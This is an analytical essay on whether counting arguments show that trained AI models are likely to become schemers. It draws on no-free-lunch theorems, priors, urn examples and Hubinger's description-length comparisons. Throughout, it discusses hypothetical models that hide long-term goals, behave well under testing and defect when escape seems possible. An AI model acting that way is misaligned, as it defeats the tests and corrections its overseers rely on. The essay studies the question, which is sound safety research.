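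Another commenter uses the example of a chess program to defend explaining behavior by goals. A list of the program's past habits gives no reason to expect it to promote a pawn to a knight, a rare move it has never made, but the hypothesis that the program is trying to win predicts that move whenever it is the best one. Matthew Barnett raises related doubts in a comment, and Belrose replies that she and Pope did not mean to deny that some AIs will be well described as having goals. She presents the section on goals as a fallback, needed only by readers who still accept some form of indifference.

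The attack on goal slots is therefore the weaker part of their case, but that doesn't help the strict argument much. Even if a model has a goal, it doesn't follow that training picked the goal evenly from a list. The addition example shows that training doesn't pick evenly among the functions that networks compute, and a defender of the strict argument would need a positive reason to expect it to do so among goals.

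### The same theorems against evolution

The dispute has a precedent in biology. In *No Free Lunch* (2002), William Dembski, a leading advocate of intelligent design, used Wolpert and Macready's search theorem to argue that natural selection could not have produced complex organisms. *Intelligent design and the NFL theorems* (Olle Häggström, 2007) sets out the reasoning. There are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible DNA sequences up to the length of the human genome, and such a small share would produce a complex organism that a blind search would need between 10^1,000 and 10^1,000,000,000 attempts, far more than the age of the Earth allows. By the theorem, no search method does better than blind search on average. Dembski's argument concludes that evolution must fail too, unless somebody built information about the target into the process.

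Häggström, a mathematician, accepts the theorem and most of the arithmetic. He objects to the averaging, which gives every possible fitness function the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing the fitness of each DNA sequence separately at random.

If fitness values were independent, changing a single letter of a healthy person's DNA would be as bad as assembling a new genome at random, and would almost certainly not produce a living creature. Given the human mutation rate, none of us would be alive. Real fitness landscapes are clustered, meaning that similar sequences tend to have similar fitness, which lets a search by small steps work. This is the biological version of Igel and Toussaint's point about neighbouring inputs.

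Wolpert had already replied to Dembski in 2002, in an essay whose title describes his treatment of the theorems as "written in jello". Häggström cites the essay as the source of the objection that the theorems don't apply to species that evolve together. He rejects the objection because it is easy to devise a version of the theorem for that case. He thinks the problem is instead the uniform distribution.

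Dembski also argued that a landscape so well suited to evolution itself needs a designer. Häggström answers that clustering needs no such explanation, because similar causes tend to have similar effects throughout nature.

Working proteins resemble other working proteins. The ones that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so evolution could make one by modifying the other. Creationists who calculate the odds against a protein overlook this when they assume that all its parts must come together at once. Gyges extends the comparison to AI, finding the same mistake in writings by Yudkowsky, such as a 2013 essay warning that a superintelligence "with a randomly generated utility function" would do nothing worthwhile. Developers, however, start from existing systems and from data that people wrote, and they can study each system before building the next.

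Creationists conclude that there must be a "God of the gaps", and Gyges calls the corresponding conclusion about AI "doom of the gaps". The comparison is fair for arguments that treat the size of the space of possible minds as a probability. It goes too far if it suggests that structure is reassuring in itself, because clustering explains how evolution can find organisms that reproduce well, and many of those organisms are parasites.

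*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) comes closer to what the precedent supports. In a discussion below the essay, its author considers all possible genomes for animals at least as intelligent as a mouse. Only a vanishingly small fraction of them would produce legs, but selection produces legs again and again. A trait can therefore be extremely rare among the possibilities and still be the normal outcome of a particular process. The author adds that nobody knows how hard it is to build a process that reliably produces AI that will not kill us. Unlike Belrose and Pope, this author gives counts some weight as evidence, but less the further they are from how developers train AI.

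### Did people engineer overfitting away?

Belrose and Pope's evidence comes from methods that researchers spent decades improving. A commenter on their essay argues that this undermines the analogy between overfitting and scheming. The first attempts at training neural networks presumably went wrong in many ways, including overfitting, before people found techniques to avoid it. Someone who didn't yet know these techniques would have been right to expect overfitting. The commenter says we are in the same position with scheming and, if Yudkowsky is right, may get only one chance to solve it.

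This objection fails against the strict count. If training picked at random among the functions that fit the data, trying a trillion training methods would raise the probability of finding one that produces a function that adds correctly half the time from about 10^−185,000,000 to about 10^−184,999,988. Researchers can choose among methods that are already strongly biased towards orderly functions, but they could not have found a good method by trial and error if every method sampled evenly, so the bias must have existed before they refined it.

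The objection is stronger against the broader claim that deep learning is "strongly biased toward networks that generalize the way humans want". Another commenter finds this misleading and likens it to saying that the laws of ballistics bias projectiles towards the targets people want to hit. Gunners hit their targets because they have learned how projectiles fly and aim accordingly. The defence in the thread is that the architectures are designed to work well, that human brains work on similar principles, and that people and models share a world and see similar data.

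The critics answer that developers choose architectures for their scores on particular measures, such as error on held-out data, and that a schemer could score well on all of them. This is the most important difference between overfitting and scheming. Testing a network on data it has not seen reveals overfitting, so researchers could discard the methods that caused it, but a schemer deliberately behaves well in tests.

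Belrose and Pope's side replies that the shift from training to use is quite mild in practice, and that developers regularly retrain models on data from actual use. On this view, the small remaining difference matters only to someone who already believes the model is scheming and waiting to exploit it. A critic responds with the example of a network trained to recognise tanks on daytime photographs with tanks and night-time photographs without them. The network may learn to detect daylight instead, and one can worry about this without first assuming that it has happened. The example supports a general worry about models learning unwanted rules, but it doesn't show that scheming is a likely one.

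### From a failed argument to a low probability

Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously in future AI systems is "perhaps 0.1% or less". In the comments they explain that "spontaneously" excludes models that people train to scheme. One commenter agrees that there are plenty of bad arguments for scheming but puts the probability of it emerging spontaneously at about 25%.

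Refuting an argument for a claim removes the support that the argument gave, but doesn't show that the claim is false. Suppose someone started with odds of 1 to 9 for scheming (10%), and the counting argument tripled the odds to 1 to 3 (25%). Dropping the argument brings this person back to 10%. To get from there to 0.1%, or odds of 1 to 999, they would need evidence that favours "no scheming" by a factor of 111.

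Barnett agrees that the strict argument is very weak and that the hazy one is weak, but he objects that "no evidence" is an overstatement and that 0.1% is far too confident. He thinks a more plausible route to scheming is that the data and rewards developers use might mistakenly favour models that scheme over honest ones. Belrose replies that "no evidence" fairly describes a negligible amount, and that she need not address the other route until someone proposes concretely what it would look like. Carlsmith points out that his report also contains arguments that depend on the path training takes. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal early on, for reasons unrelated to scheming, and starts to scheme once it understands its situation.

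One way to defend a figure as low as 0.1% is to deny that scheming deserved a starting probability as high as 10%. On this view, most of the work of supporting a hypothesis is showing that it is worth considering at all, and specific stories about the inner life of future machines don't deserve attention without good arguments. In the comment thread, a critic replies that job applicants and politicians under pressure to please often misrepresent their motives, which is reason enough to consider the hypothesis. The answer is that a table of stored responses can also be under pressure to give good outputs, so the critic needs to show that the same mechanism operates in people and AI systems, not just that the word "pressure" applies to both.

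The other defence is to offer evidence against scheming. Belrose and Pope do this briefly, arguing for instance that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle signs that it can escape. Carlsmith considers this line of inquiry more productive, and says that good evidence of this kind could quickly outweigh whatever the counting argument suggests. The success of learning is not such evidence by itself, because one would still have to show that the bias behind that success makes schemers less likely.

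Turner claims less than Belrose and Pope. Turner thinks that without the counting argument, scheming is substantially less likely, and researchers can rely more on experiments and less on methods designed for the worst case. But Turner still wants tests for scheming, and decisive countermeasures if anyone observes a model seeking power on its own.

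## The view that counting expresses ignorance, and what a uniform prior assumes

Carlsmith accepts that someone who counted functions would have expected neural networks to overfit, and that this expectation was wrong, but in his reply to Belrose and Pope he denies that it was unreasonable. Someone who doesn't know what training favours still has to divide their confidence among the possibilities, and he thinks the more numerous kinds should get a good deal of it.

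### Bob and the thousand Chinese restaurants

Carlsmith imagines a man called Bob, who went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. A stranger who knows nothing about Bob's tastes has to guess which kind he chose. Carlsmith's intuition is that the stranger should assign a "hefty" probability to Chinese. He gives no figure, but weighting every restaurant equally would make it 1000/1101, or about 91%.

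The stranger then learns that Bob also went out the week before. The city has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, so by the same reasoning the stranger would have guessed that Bob went to a cinema. Bob played golf, because he likes it more. Carlsmith doubts that this should change the stranger's guess about the restaurant much. People who reason from ignorance will often give high probabilities to things that turn out to be false, and he asks what other rule would do better. The cinema stands for overfitting and the Chinese restaurant for scheming.

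How much the golf matters depends on what the two choices have in common. Suppose the stranger initially considers two theories equally likely. Either Bob picks venues at random, or he goes by taste and each of the three kinds of venue is equally likely to be his favourite, regardless of how many venues of that kind there are. The probability of a Chinese restaurant is then 62%. Golf is more likely if Bob goes by taste (1/3) than if he picks at random (100/1101), so hearing about it lowers the probability that he picks at random from 50% to 21%, and the probability of a Chinese restaurant from 62% to 46%.

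Carlsmith is therefore right that one failed guess can leave a substantial probability. More failures of the same kind would lower it towards 1/3, but not below it. For that, the stranger would need evidence about food, for example that Bob sought out Mexican restaurants in another city where Chinese ones were far more common.

The network that learned addition practically rules out the idea that SGD picks functions at random, so the evidence here is much stronger than one game of golf. But the stranger's fallback of 1/3 is still a uniform prior, over kinds of restaurant instead of individual restaurants. For AI, the fallback depends on the list of kinds. Scheming gets a probability of 1/2 if the kinds are "schemer" and "non-schemer", and 1/4 if the non-schemers are divided into three kinds.

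The example may also be appealing partly because the number of restaurants is evidence about local tastes, including Bob's, since a thousand Chinese restaurants can stay open only if many people eat there. The number of possible schemer goals is not similar evidence about training, because nothing like customer demand produced the list of goals.

Carlsmith has other examples in which no lottery picked the outcome. If one of the thousand people in a town is the murderer, most people are drawn to a probability near 1/1000 that it is Mortimer P. Snodgrass. They are drawn to the same answer for the chance that someone who wakes up in one of a thousand white rooms is in room 734. Carlsmith says that critics of the principle of indifference need an account of such cases that also explains why similar reasoning shouldn't lead to worry about schemers.

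Part of the explanation may be that these examples come with an obvious list of things to count. If the thousand people live in 400 households and Snodgrass lives alone, weighting households equally would give him a probability of 1/400. People count individuals instead because they know that individuals commit murders. Nobody has comparable knowledge of which things to count when training produces a goal.

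### What type of model does training prefer?

The success of learning could also be direct evidence about which models SGD favors, just as Bob's search for Mexican food is direct evidence about which food he prefers. On this argument, success shows that SGD favors models of some type X, and schemers are not of type X, so SGD is unlikely to produce them. Carlsmith finds this argument interesting but wants to know what X is.

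One answer is that SGD favours "natural" models, but this leaves open whether schemers are natural. Another is that it favours models that behave similarly on training data and new data. Carlsmith replies that, in one sense, a schemer does this too, because it pursues the same goal on both, like the robot that wants to be at B. Belrose and Pope suggest that networks favour functions with small changes in output. This counts against schemers if the bias concerns outward behaviour, but much less clearly if it concerns the goal behind the behaviour.

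Carlsmith would also want X to make correct predictions about models that learn an unwanted goal without scheming. The agent that learned to go to the end of the level instead of collecting the coin still generalised well enough to get there. A preference that explains successful learning therefore has to allow for such cases, and it would need some further feature to exclude schemers.

The candidate that Carlsmith considers most salient is simplicity, and he worries that it favours schemers.

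### Averaging over priors

Wolpert once defended equal weights in learning theory on similar grounds. In 1996 he accepted that some learners would be better than others under a different weighting of target functions, but argued that, without evidence, the new weighting could just as well favour a rival learner. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* quotes him as calling it "misguided at best" to reply that the theorems don't apply to one's favourite learner because the real world is not uniform. He also pointed out that learners perform equally well again if one averages over all possible priors. He concluded that uniform distributions are "the average case (!)" rather than a pathological one.

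The example of a single bowl of oatmeal shows why the two averages agree. Suppose a prior gives probability *p* to the bowl being tasty. The expected error is 1 − *p* for a learner that predicts "tasty" and *p* for one that predicts "not tasty". If every value of *p* from 0 to 1 gets equal weight, both learners have an average error of 1/2. But the average value of *p* is then also 1/2, so anyone who averages this way ends up with the uniform prior that the averaging was meant to support.

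Other weights give other results. If the weight of a prior grows in proportion to *p*, the average value of *p* is 2/3, and the learner that predicts "tasty" has an expected error of only 1/3. Equal weights for priors need a justification as much as equal weights for functions did. Anyone who tries to justify them by averaging over all possible weightings of priors must then justify the weights used in that average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald call Wolpert's move to a higher level "clearly inconclusive" for this reason.

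Sterkenburg and Grünwald also disagree with Wolpert about who bears the burden of proof. Wolpert put it on the user of a learning method, who must show that the true prior suits the method. His critics largely accepted this. For example, Rao, Gordon and Spears (1995), in *For Every Generalization Action, Is There Really an Equal and Opposite Reaction?*, conjectured that our world has strong regularities and hoped that science would eventually give a reasonable estimate of the true prior. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the critics should instead have asked Wolpert to justify *his* prior. They go further and ask why anyone should believe in a "true" prior over learning problems at all. Wolpert seems to have had in mind physical chances that someone with enough knowledge of physics and psychology could in principle calculate.

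Wolpert now treats the averaging only as a mathematical tool. This protects the theorems from the objection, but then the averaging alone gives no reason to expect any particular outcome. A defender of the strict counting argument cannot give the same reply, because that argument is meant to support a prediction about what training will produce.

### Equal weights can express a strong belief

A uniform prior can rule out learning from experience, even though it can look like the absence of an opinion. In 1854 the mathematician George Boole considered a bag in which each ball is equally likely to be black or white. He wrote that, on that assumption, "past experience does not in this case affect future experience".

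Carnap (1955), in *Statistical and Inductive Probability*, works out an example with four balls drawn from an urn. The balls can come out in 16 orders of black and white, and the number of black balls can be anything from 0 to 4. The principle of indifference could apply to the 16 orders or to the five totals. If it applies to the totals, each total has probability 1/5, divided equally among the orders with that total.

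| Black balls | Number of orders | Probability of each order, if all orders are equally likely | Probability of each order, if all totals are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/16 | 1/30 |
| 1 | 4 | 1/16 | 1/20 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/16 | 1/5 |

Suppose the first three balls are black. Only two orders remain, one ending in black and one in white. If all orders were equally likely at the start, the fourth ball is black with probability 1/2. If all totals were equally likely, the two remaining orders have weights of 1/5 and 1/20, so the fourth ball is black with probability 4/5. Laplace's rule also gives (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 4/5.

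Carnap rejects equal weights for orders because they violate what he calls the principle of learning from experience: other things being equal, an event is more probable the more often similar events have happened before. With equal weights for orders, the probability that the fourth ball is black is 1/2 whatever the first three were. Carnap notes that Charles Sanders Peirce and Ludwig Wittgenstein proposed equal weights for orders.

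Rao and colleagues make the same objection to the no-free-lunch theorems. They say that a uniform prior over target functions defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". They also show that the theorems hold for some non-uniform priors, but only those with certain symmetries, and they see no reason to believe in advance that the world has those symmetries.

The belief gets stronger as the sequence gets longer. If all sequences of a thousand coin tosses are equally likely, the probability of getting between 400 and 600 heads is more than 99.9999999%. If all totals of heads from 0 to 1,000 are equally likely, it is about 20%. Someone who claims to know nothing about the coin should not be nearly certain, before the first toss, that the total will fall in that range. Schurz (2019) points out in *The No Free Lunch Theorem* that, under a uniform prior over infinite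 sequences of 0s and 1s, the probability is 1 that the share of 1s approaches 1/2 and also 1 that no computer program can generate the sequence.

None of this rules out giving equal probabilities to the possible outcomes of a single event. Carnap describes an observer who knows that a die is heavily loaded towards one face but not which one. He thinks this observer should still give each face a probability of 1/6 on the next throw. It would be arbitrary to expect one face more than another. The observer is not predicting that the faces will come up equally often, and knows that they won't.

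A die that the observer knows is loaded, but not in which direction, is probably the best model for Carlsmith's position, since he can know that SGD strongly favors some outcomes without knowing which. But after ten throws with eight sixes, the observer should expect another six. The observer can learn this only by not giving equal probability to every *sequence* of throws. So an observer can consider each face equally likely on the first throw and still learn from many throws. The no-free-lunch theorems need the much stronger assumption that all whole sequences, or functions, are equally likely.

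### Roger White's count in favour of induction

In 2015 the philosopher Roger White instead tried to use counting to defend induction, the practice of projecting past patterns into the future. He argued that induction is reliable because it succeeds on far more possible sequences of events than it fails on. Schurz replies that no particular method of prediction succeeds on far more sequences than it fails on.

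One method predicts whichever digit has been more common so far, and predicts 1 at the start and after a tie. It is always right on 1111… but always wrong on 0101…, where a method that makes the opposite predictions is always right. White could answer that a more refined inductive method would detect the alternation. Schurz describes such a method, which looks for repeated pairs of digits, but it fails completely on 10011001…, where the opposite method succeeds. Methods that look for longer patterns have the same problem on longer sequences.

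As in the example of three days of oatmeal, all methods that always predict 0 or 1 have the same spread of scores. Over ten rounds, an inductive method gets at least eight predictions right on 56 of the 1,024 possible sequences, and so does the method that always makes the opposite predictions. White's account allows a method to make no prediction when it detects no pattern. If a skipped round counts as half a success, like a random guess, some methods have fewer extreme scores than others, but every method's average success rate over all sequences is still exactly one half.

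White might instead mean that more sequences have at least one successful inductive method than have at least one successful method of the opposite kind. Schurz conjectures that this is also false but has no proof. He adds that it wouldn't help much even if it were true, because no single method succeeds on every sequence where at least one inductive method does.

It doesn't follow that totals should be weighted equally. Schurz thinks there is no objective answer to which uniform prior is more natural, and that every prior is biased in some respect. Wolpert objects to equal weights for totals because statistical physics uses equal weights for patterns. Physicists who model a magnet as a large collection of spins, each pointing up or down, treat every arrangement of the spins as equally likely. Much of thermodynamics depends on such assumptions, and thousands of experiments support them. These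 experiments are a good reason to use a uniform prior over arrangements of spins, but they support it as a hypothesis about magnets, not as a neutral starting point for someone who knows nothing.

### The same cube with three probabilities

Equal weights also give different answers when the same possibilities are described in different words. Carnap replaces the black balls in his example with blue ones and asks for the probability that all four balls are white. Equal weights for orders give 1/16. Distinguishing dark blue from light blue raises the number of orders from 16 to 81, which lowers the probability to 1/81. With equal weights for totals, the same change lowers it from 1/5 to 1/15. Carnap therefore allows each method only for one fixed list of properties, such as all those that matter to a given investigation.

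The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrated the difficulty with a factory that makes cubes, and his example can be turned into a problem for learners. All that anyone knows is that the edges of the cubes are at most 2 cm long. A learner sees some features of a cube, such as its colour, and has to predict its size. Three customers want the sizes in different forms:

- One wants to know whether the edge is at most 1 cm or longer. There are two labels, so a uniform prior over target functions gives "at most 1 cm" a probability of 1/2.
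- Another asks about the area of a face, which can be up to 4 cm², in steps of 1 cm². There are four labels, and "at most 1 cm²" gets 1/4.
- Another asks about the volume, which can be up to 8 cm³, in steps of 1 cm³. There are eight labels, and "at most 1 cm³" gets 1/8.

For a cube, having an edge of at most 1 cm, a face area of at most 1 cm² and a volume of at most 1 cm³ are equivalent conditions. The three answers therefore give contradictory probabilities for the same claim. As in the earlier examples, training data would not change any of them.

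Treating edge length as the right description is an assumption about cubes, and the uniform prior was supposed to express the lack of any. The physicist Edwin Jaynes hoped to use symmetries to identify the right description. Van Fraassen accepted that this works in some cases, but showed that it fails for a similar puzzle about a mixture of wine and water.

### Justification relative to a model

If no prior is neutral, learning methods may seem impossible to justify. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this worry to the philosopher David Hume, who thought that all induction assumes nature is uniform, meaning that the future will resemble the past. (Uniform here means orderly, whereas a uniform prior implies disorder.) Hume argued that logic cannot establish this assumption, and that experience cannot either, because any argument from experience already relies on it.

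They draw on a reply by the philosopher Elliott Sober. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. A cook predicting whether oatmeal will be tasty relies on beliefs about oatmeal, and an engineer predicting whether a bridge will hold relies on beliefs about steel. Neither needs a general theory of how orderly the universe is.

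Many learning methods depend on assumptions that the user supplies. A Bayesian method, for example, updates a prior as data come in, and it gives no output until the user supplies that prior. If the prior states the user's beliefs, those beliefs imply that the method is the best available. Users who choose a prior partly for convenience can still get a weaker guarantee. If the prior is suitable and the truth is among the possibilities it allows, the method's predictions approach the best possible ones as data accumulate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that a user with good reason to believe the model also has good reason to trust the method. They admit that this doesn't fully answer the sceptic, since the reasons for the model will rest on earlier inductions with assumptions of their own.

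Schurz looks for a justification that needs no such assumptions. He proposes combining the available methods of prediction and giving more weight to those that have predicted well so far. In the long run, the combination does at least as well as the best of them, whatever the world is like. It is of little help in predicting scheming at present, because it needs a long record of predictions that came out true or false, and successful schemers would hide some of the results.

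### What follows for counts of goals

A forecast about goals needs a model of training, just as a learning method needs a model. The strict counting argument assumes that training is equally likely to produce each training-compatible goal. If there are a thousand schemer goals for every non-schemer goal, as in the earlier case, anyone who accepts this assumption must be 99.9% sure that a trained model is a schemer before learning anything about how training works. That confidence is hard to present as ignorance, and it resembles the near-certainty about 400 to 600 heads. Carlsmith's hazy argument avoids this problem, but it gives no ratio, so it doesn't show how much worry is appropriate.

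As with the urn, how much we can learn from other models depends on the prior. Suppose researchers could reliably read a model's goals, examined a hundred similarly trained models, and found no schemers. Someone who gave equal prior weight to every sequence of goals would still put the probability that the next model is a schemer at 99.9%. Someone who gave equal prior weight to every possible *rate* of scheming would put it at (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%. Carlsmith considers empirical work the most promising source of evidence about scheming, which makes sense only under a prior more like the second.

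Goals have the same problem as the cube, because people can describe and divide them in many ways. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a May 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, compares this problem to a puzzle from the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. In the puzzle, an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if one picks the line's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

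According to the post, calling a line or a goal "random" has no meaning until someone says how it was chosen. Counting goals reduces a complicated mind to one feature and can distort proportions as badly as maps that show Greenland almost as large as Africa. The author thinks people should study the process that selects AI systems instead of arguing about the size of a space, and distrusts confident predictions of either doom or safety.

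A commenter replies that the same problem arises in choosing a probability distribution over possible minds. Many distributions may be reasonable, but almost none of them give a large share of the probability to minds that value human happiness. The commenter imagines an enormous network with its weights set at random. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, and a few of those would be friendly, but making friendliness likely would require building a lot of very specific information into the choice of weights.

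The author calls this "a counting argument about counting arguments". The commenter's argument repeats Wolpert's step from functions to priors, since "almost all weightings" already assumes some way of weighing the weightings. But it is stronger than Wolpert's in one respect. The answers in the cube example differed only modestly, from 1/8 to 1/2. If every weighting that anyone would seriously propose made friendly minds rarer than one in a million, it would matter little which weighting was right. The author concedes that random weights are not an unreasonable starting point, but answers with the earlier example of legs, which are rare among possible genomes and common among animals.

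The two also disagree about whether one can decline to give a probability. The commenter offers an imaginary bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would take it has revealed something about their probabilities. The author accepts this, but would be reluctant to bet at close to even odds and more willing as the odds became more extreme. Such a person has a range of probabilities instead of a single one, which may express ignorance more honestly than equal weights do.

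The two views are closer than they first appear, since the author agrees that counts provide some evidence and the commenter agrees that the outcome depends almost entirely on the details of training. The commenter illustrates this with made-up numbers: a chance of 1 in 10^9999 that a superintelligence with random weights is friendly, perhaps 20% if developers start from a model that has learned to predict human text, and perhaps 50% after further training.

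A jump of that size is less strange than it looks, because overcoming odds of 10^9999 to 1 takes about 33,000 bits of evidence, or about 4 kilobytes. A language model's training data are vastly larger, so they could supply the very specific information that the commenter asks for, just as they supply what a model needs to learn French, another ability that is extremely rare among random networks.

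But this works only for differences that show up in training. However much data there is, training scores cannot distinguish friendly goals from other goals that are compatible with training, and we can't infer from the rarity of friendly minds among all possible minds which of these goals the inductive bias of training favours.

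## The view that programs or parameters should be counted, not functions

Evan Hubinger agrees that counting functions gives the wrong prediction about overfitting. But many settings of a network's weights can compute the same function, and in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, he says that a sound argument has to count the programs or weight settings that implement each function. He says his own counting arguments always did. On this view, the parody about overfitting fails because it counts every function equally, however many ways there are to implement it.

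### Spare bits

Hubinger makes the point with an exercise in which the reader has to find the faulty step in an argument. Some data points lie on a straight line, and a learner could learn the line or memorise the points one by one.

1. There is only one way to implement the line.
2. A learner that memorises the points can do anything it likes elsewhere, so there are many ways to memorise.
3. Memorising therefore has more total probability than the line.
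4. So the learner will memorise.

Unlike Belrose and Pope, Hubinger accepts the move from "more ways" to "more probability". He rejects the first step, because a huge number of programs draw the same line. Adding comments or other junk to the shortest of them makes a new program that still draws that line.

Suppose that every program is 100 bits long and that the computer ignores whatever follows a complete set of instructions. If the line takes 20 bits, the other 80 can be anything, so 2⁸⁰ programs implement it. If a lookup table of the points takes 70 bits, only 30 are left over, so 2³⁰ programs implement it. When all 100-bit strings are equally likely, the line is 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) times as likely as the table. Allowing the table to do anything on other inputs doesn't raise this count, because instructions about those inputs have to fit into the same 30 spare bits. Making the programs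 longer doesn't change the ratio. With 1,000 bits, the counts are 2⁹⁸⁰ and 2⁹³⁰.

Each extra bit needed to specify a function halves the number of programs that compute it. A uniform prior over programs therefore gives a simplicity prior over functions, which predicts generalisation and has the same 2^(−length) weights that Lattimore and Hutter used to show that learning can beat chance.

Belrose objects that a prior with such a strong preference for short programs has nothing to do with indifference. Hubinger replies that each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and that the preference for short programs follows from this indifference. Belrose concedes that this may be a dispute about words. It mostly is, because both counts are uniform but over different lists, as with the coin and the urn. The addition experiment refutes only the uniform prior over functions.

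### Christs, Luthers and Pascals

A count that gets generalisation right might still favour schemers, and Hubinger (2022) argues that it does in the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He assumes that training is so demanding that a model can score well only if it fully understands what its trainers want. Several kinds of model would meet that standard, and he describes them with a comparison he credits to Buck Shlegeris, in which God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther follows it because he wants to do whatever the Bible tells him. Blaise Pascal, who represents the schemers, would rather be doing something else but follows it to stay out of hell.

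Hubinger then counts them. There is essentially one Christ. There are more Luthers, because there are many equivalent Bibles they could follow, and far more Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything as long as he cares about it over the long term. So a Pascal should take fewer bits to specify.

His more concrete version divides a model into a world model, a planner and an objective. All three kinds of model need the same world model and planner, so he compares only the simplest objective each could have. A Christ has to contain the whole training objective. A Luther needs a pointer that picks out the right thing in every situation. A Pascal, the schemer, needs only the simplest long-term goal, such as paperclips. As developers train for more complicated things, the first two objectives become more complex and the third stays the same, so the schemer's objective is eventually the simplest.

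*You Are What You Eat* (2025) supports the premise that the intended goal takes a long description. Human values involve many rules, exceptions and fine distinctions, so a bias towards simple solutions can favour a cruder and more dangerous one, even if the data single out the right behaviour. But Hubinger himself thinks that pretraining alone probably won't produce schemers, because predicting text is a simple objective. Carlsmith replies that he doesn't see why predicting text should be much simpler than getting reward.

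### Two sides of one coin

Hubinger starts by counting goals and ends by measuring their length. Steven Byrnes, in another comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, says that the two methods are equivalent. In his example, counting gives a long list of goals such as "the goal is aardvark" and "the goal is abacus", but only one "the goal is helpfulness". Measured by length, "the goal is" is a shorter string than "the goal is helpfulness", and a model with the shorter string could take as its goal whatever random bits came next in memory.

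Suppose the goal takes up 20 bits, exactly one of the million or so settings of those bits means helpfulness, and half of the settings are goals that would lead to scheming. Schemers then outnumber helpful models by 2¹⁹ to 1. Comparing description lengths gives the same ratio, because it takes 20 bits to specify "helpfulness" and one bit to specify "something in the scheming half", a difference of 19 bits.

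However, only the description of the whole group is short, and describing any individual schemer still takes all 20 bits. Carlsmith calls the group's kind of simplicity "trivial simplicity" and warns against confusing it with the real kind. If everyone in a town is equally likely to be the murderer, "the murderer is a man" is simpler than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only in the sense that it is more probable. So Byrnes is right about the equivalence, but that equivalence also means the group's simplicity adds no support beyond the count. Hubinger's comparison of the simplest goal in each class is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

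The two ways of comparing classes can also give different answers. If each goal is weighted by 2^(−length), a thousand goals of equal length together have about the same weight as one goal ten bits shorter. A large number of schemer goals can therefore make up for only a modest difference in length.

One commenter asks what counting still contributes once goals have weights. Most lottery tickets lose, which is good reason to expect a given ticket to lose, because every ticket has the same chance. But if a biased coin comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost all possible guesses about the bias are wrong. Another commenter answers that you multiply each number by its relative probability, and that under every reasonable weighting, most of the total still falls on goals that people wouldn't want.

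The arithmetic in that answer is correct and matches the earlier formula for the odds of a schemer. But the whole argument now depends on the claim about every reasonable weighting, and the commenter gives no calculation to support that claim.

### Compression and the goal slot

John Wentworth agrees that Belrose and Pope refute a common version of the counting argument, but says that a better version works through compression. Wentworth (2022), in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It ...*, explains that if a network needs only a few of its parameters to carry out a method, the rest can vary without changing what it does. The method then fills a larger volume of the space of weight settings, so training is more likely to find it. This is the same as the example of the spare bits, with parameters in place of bits. Wentworth considers this the main reason that very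 large networks generalise at all. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) found that the advantage of gradient training over randomly sampled weights generally shrinks as the training data grow.

Wentworth applies the same reasoning to planning. For a network that faces many kinds of problem, a single routine that takes any problem and returns a plan would be more compact than a separate method for each. The routine is also useful within one problem. Finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding routes to places on the way, such as Sacramento, so the routine has to accept different destinations. Such a routine has something close to the goal slot that Belrose and Pope consider too inefficient.

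In the comments, one of the essay's authors calls this argument confused, asks for a rigorous definition of search, and says that networks are biased either against internal search or only towards harmless forms of it. Wentworth concedes that nobody understands search or the biases of networks well enough to make a formal argument. He also doubts that internal search saves space in the architectures of the time, and expects most of the danger to come from different architectures in the future.

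Even if Wentworth is right, compression explains only why a model would have a goal slot. A slot that can hold any goal can hold the intended one, so the question of how much information it takes to specify each goal remains open.

### The price of a goal and the price of scheming

In an invented example, each model is a string of 1,000 bits, and the world model and planner take up 600 of them. A model with the intended goal also needs bits to specify that goal. A schemer needs bits to specify its own goal, plus any machinery for working out that it should cooperate now and when it should stop.

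| Bits for the intended goal | Bits for the schemer's goal | Bits for scheming machinery | Versions of the intended model | Versions of the schemer | Which is likelier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 20 | 2³⁴⁰ | 2³⁷⁰ | Schemer, by a billion to one |
| 25 | 10 | 20 | 2³⁷⁵ | 2³⁷⁰ | Intended model, by 32 to 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 20 | 2³⁸⁵ | 2³⁷⁰ | Intended model, by 33,000 to 1 |
| 15 | 10 | 0 | 2³⁸⁵ | 2³⁹⁰ | Schemer, by 32 to 1 |

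Schemers outnumber models with the intended goal whenever that goal takes more to specify than the schemer's goal and the machinery for scheming combined. A schemer could have almost any goal, but this matters only because the schemer's goal can then be a simple one.

Carlsmith gives reasons to think that the intended goal takes few parameters to specify. He estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters devotes 1% of them to 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty, each concept takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. More importantly, a schemer needs these concepts too, because it has to represent what its trainers want. The relevant number is therefore only the extra parameters needed to use a concept as a goal once the model has it.

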